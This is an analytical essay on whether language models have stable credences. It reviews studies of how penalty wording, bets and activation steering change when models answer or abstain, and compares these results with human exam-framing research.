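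"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four standards for judging whether a model's internal state counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A wording failure bears most directly on use. A model could give the date 1869 a credence of 0.8 under both wordings, and 0.2 to its being wrong, and still fail to act on these numbers when the prompt describes a bet. Its credences would be coherent, but the model would make less use of them than it should. Because each standard is a matter of degree, this would make the state less belief-like without ruling it out as a belief.

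Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model normally mean a real mental state, of the same kind that people have, that helps cause its behaviour. They think language models plausibly have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. For example, researchers can use a model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. The activity therefore contains information about truth, but that information might not be a belief. Keeling and Street note that the same prediction would be possible if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

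Keeling and Street also doubt that the usual methods measure credences, even if models have them. One method asks the same question many times and counts the replies. Suppose a model says "yes" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1. The same model would say "yes" 90% of the time at 0.5 and only 63% at 2. Another method reads the probability the model assigns to the word "yes", but that probability can differ between "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" Keeling and Street see no principled reason to prefer one of these prompts. So if a measured credence falls from 0.8 to 0.7 when a prompt mentions a bet, the credence may have changed, or the new prompt may only have changed the measurement.

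*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check a stated probability without assuming what the model values. If the stated probability is a genuine belief, it should contain all the information about the event that the model uses in deciding. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients and treats 40 of them. If 18 of the treated patients are ill (45%) and only 12 of the 60 others are (20%), the model's choices reflect information about the disease that its stated probability left out. The model should also become steadily more likely to treat as its stated probability rises. On four medical tasks, Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities did leave out information, though only a little for the strongest models.

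A model can pass both of these checks under each wording and still answer under one and abstain under the other. The checks allow any set of values, so a model that dislikes betting would look like an agent with genuine beliefs and a higher threshold for bets. If a model fails the checks, its stated probability is a poor guide to what it acts on. A change of decision that contradicts that probability might then be consistent with a belief the model hasn't reported.

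Smolin and Wilder start from the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. They don't claim that this view is correct, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything. In one of their examples, a model gives an event a 60% chance but rejects a bet on it at 2 to 1, when any chance above one third should be enough to accept. On this predictive view, the model can still have a belief about the event, as long as a single hidden number accounts for both replies. Smolin and Wilder suggest that this is often true of weaker models, which seem to have degrees of belief but don't convert them to probabilities the same way under every wording.

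A model might also have a stable belief that is a range of probabilities rather than a single number. Suppose it puts the chance that the date 1869 is right between 0.70 and 0.85. At a threshold of 0.75, neither answering nor abstaining is clearly better, so an irrelevant detail of the wording could settle the choice even though the range stays the same. This would explain flips only on questions where the range includes the threshold. If the model also flipped on questions it almost always gets right, those flips would need a different explanation.

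### When the wording is a hint

Two wordings can imply the same payoffs and still give a model different information. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) makes this point about people. A speaker is more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full earlier, so a listener can learn something about its earlier state from the choice of words, even though "half full" describes the same amount of water. A listener who reacts differently to the two descriptions isn't necessarily irrational.

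The wording of a penalty could act as evidence in the same way. Suppose a model estimates that 10% of quiz questions are trick questions, and that its first answer is right on 40% of those and 84% of the rest. Its overall credence is about 0.80. If a deduction of 3 points suggests a strict examiner, and the model raises its estimate of the share of trick questions to 30%, its credence falls to 0.71. It should then abstain at a threshold of 0.75. If the prompt stated the same threshold as a percentage, without suggesting a strict examiner, its credence would stay at about 0.80 and it would answer.

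An experimenter could remove most of the hint in the rule's wording by telling the model that the wording was chosen at random. If the model still switched between answering and abstaining as often, hints would be a less likely cause. Every prompt could include the same statement, so it wouldn't create a new difference between the wordings.

### People also react to how an exam describes its penalty

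Exam designers have used two equivalent scoring rules for decades. On a test with five options per question, one rule takes away a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, and the other gives a fifth of a point for a blank. The confidence threshold for answering is 0.2 under both, so a blind guess scores the same on average as a blank. A student with 30 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 blanks scores 27.5 under the penalty and 32 under the reward. Multiplying any penalty score on this 50-question test by 0.8 and adding 10 gives the reward score, so the two rules rank students in the same order if their answers don't change.

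Researchers have long asked whether rewording a penalty changes people's answers. In 1969, Traub, Hambleton and Singh compared a promised reward with a threatened penalty on a vocabulary test. Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Flascher (2002), in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, asked people how certain they would need to be before answering questions on hypothetical tests. People were more willing to guess when the scoring rule presented the outcomes as losses, or when they expected a low grade and so saw themselves as already losing. A final experiment with a more realistic test gave similar results. The findings point to a shift in the threshold for answering, because most of the study measured the certainty people required rather than their answers.

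Balart, Ezquerra and Hernandez-Arenaz (2022) found a similar effect in a field experiment, *Framing Effects on Risk-Taking Behavior*. University students left fewer multiple-choice questions blank when the rules described every outcome short of full marks as a loss.

These results fit prospect theory, in which people are more willing to take risks when they face losses. If a student weighs each gain or loss by the square root of its size, the threshold for answering on the five-option test rises from 0.20 to 0.33 under the penalty and to 0.45 under the reward. This student would leave more blanks under the reward, even with the same knowledge and credences.

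If people fail the test too, failing it can't by itself show that a system has no beliefs, unless most people have none either. A more reasonable conclusion is that ordinary beliefs guide choices imperfectly. Smolin and Wilder similarly note that people also give contradictory answers and react to how a question is framed.

The comparison doesn't show that language models have beliefs. There is much other evidence that people have them, including what they say about their own minds. A model's reports of confidence are weaker evidence because, as Keeling and Street point out, a model learns to imitate human language and so might report a credence whether or not it has one. The size of the effect also matters. A student who leaves a few more blanks has changed only some close decisions, but OLMo 3 changed at least half of its decisions between the wording that gave only points and the wording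 that gave only a percentage.

### Changing a model's confidence from the inside

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered a model's confidence directly to test whether it affects the model's choice to abstain. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option for abstaining, and instructed it to choose the fifth option if no answer seemed clearly correct.

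The researchers took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 where it had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where it had only weakly preferred it. They averaged the model's internal activity for each group and subtracted the weak-preference average from the strong-preference one, which gave a pattern associated with higher confidence. They then added this pattern to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model processed 500 other questions.

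Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions when its confidence was left unchanged. Abstention fell to 7.0% with the strongest increase in confidence and rose to 66.5% with the strongest decrease. The pattern clearly affects the choice, so Gemma's abstentions aren't just a fixed reaction to the wording of the prompt.

It is less clear that the pattern represents a credence. The two groups of questions differed in how strongly the model preferred its answer to abstaining, so it could partly represent a willingness to answer. A person can become more willing to answer without becoming more sure of the answer, and either change would look the same in the results.

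Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities statistically. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice. But their measure of confidence included the probability that the model gave to abstaining. The model always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when it gave abstaining a higher probability than any real answer. The measure therefore contained much of what it was supposed to explain, and the 67% doesn't show that the model's credence in its answers was the main cause.

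The same model, Gemma, was also very sensitive to wording. In another part of the study, the prompt told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated percentage. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and its abstentions didn't depend significantly on the threshold. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions with 13 of the paraphrases, and on every question with the one the researchers chose. A model can therefore have an internal signal that affects abstention and still respond very differently to paraphrases of one rule. This is a strong reason not to infer that a model lacks such a signal just because its abstentions change with the wording.

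GPT-4o reacted to the stated threshold but didn't follow it exactly. According to the fitted curve, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 46%, although a model that followed the rule would have answered. Across the four models, the rise in the threshold that offset a 1 percentage point rise in confidence ranged from 0.66 points for Gemma to 1.80 points for GPT-4o. It would have been 1 point for a model that followed the rule, and only DeepSeek came close to that.

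These estimates used confidence that the researchers had measured beforehand, with no option to abstain. When they instead measured GPT-4o's confidence under the threshold instruction, that confidence predicted the decision almost by itself, and the stated threshold added little. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this later confidence already reflected the decision. If a researcher measured confidence this way under two wordings, it could differ between them and match the model's choice each time. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that a change in credence had caused the model to switch between answering and abstaining.

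The study also suggests that a model may have more than one kind of confidence. The confidence implied by a model's output probabilities was only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, with the confidence it stated when shown its own answer. In all four models, each measure helped predict abstention even after controlling for the other. If a points wording made a model rely more on one signal and a bet made it rely more on the other, the model could answer one question but not a second under the points wording, and do the reverse under the bet, even if both signals were stable. Smolin and Wilder found that a second confidence measure added little, but their models reasoned before each decision, while most of the models in this study had to reply with a single digit.

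A further experiment could apply the same change in confidence under several equivalent wordings. If a pattern taken from the points prompt changed decisions equally well when the penalty was worded as a bet, the model would probably be using the same signal under both wordings. Kumaran and colleagues used their pattern in the same prompt they took it from, so their results don't show whether it would work under another wording.

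### Why consistent decisions are not proof either

A model could make the same decisions under every wording without having a credence in any particular answer. Suppose it judges only how hard each kind of question is, and answers when a question seems easy enough. It might treat the opening dates of the Suez Canal and the Corinth Canal as equally hard and answer both or neither, even if it always gets the first right and usually gets the second wrong. If it adjusted its difficulty cut-off correctly for each stated threshold, it would still make the same decision under equivalent wordings.

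Moon found signs of this in OLMo 3 after training it to abstain when its adjusted rating of its own answer was below the threshold. The trained model chose which questions to answer better than a simple rule based on their subject and popularity, but no better than a rule based on how often other models answered each question correctly. It also did no better than a version of OLMo 3 trained on another model's ratings instead of its own. Moon therefore describes what the model learned as an expectation about difficulty rather than knowledge of itself. With the same training, Qwen2.5-7B chose questions slightly better when it learned from its own ratings than from another model's, but this test used only one training run.

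Kumaran and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's confidence or a question's difficulty better predicted when the model abstained. They measured difficulty by asking it each question 20 times, with the four answers in different positions, and recording how often it was right. Its confidence on a single occasion predicted abstention far better than difficulty did, and difficulty added little once the analysis included confidence. The model's abstentions therefore did not just reflect how hard the questions were overall.

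But the comparison also raises a doubt about stability. The researchers note that moving the answers to different positions changed the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. A stable credence that a certain person won an award shouldn't depend on whether the name is listed second or fourth. The confidence that best predicted GPT-4o's choices may therefore have depended partly on the layout, which would mean that confidence can guide a choice without being stable.

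A researcher could separate credence from difficulty by keeping the question the same and changing the proposed answer. For example, the researcher could ask the model whether to submit 1869 as the year the Suez Canal opened, and in a separate conversation whether to submit 1867. The question is equally hard both times, so a model that goes by difficulty should make the same decision. A model that goes by its credence in the answer should be more likely to submit the date it gives more credence, whether the penalty is worded as points, a percentage or a bet.
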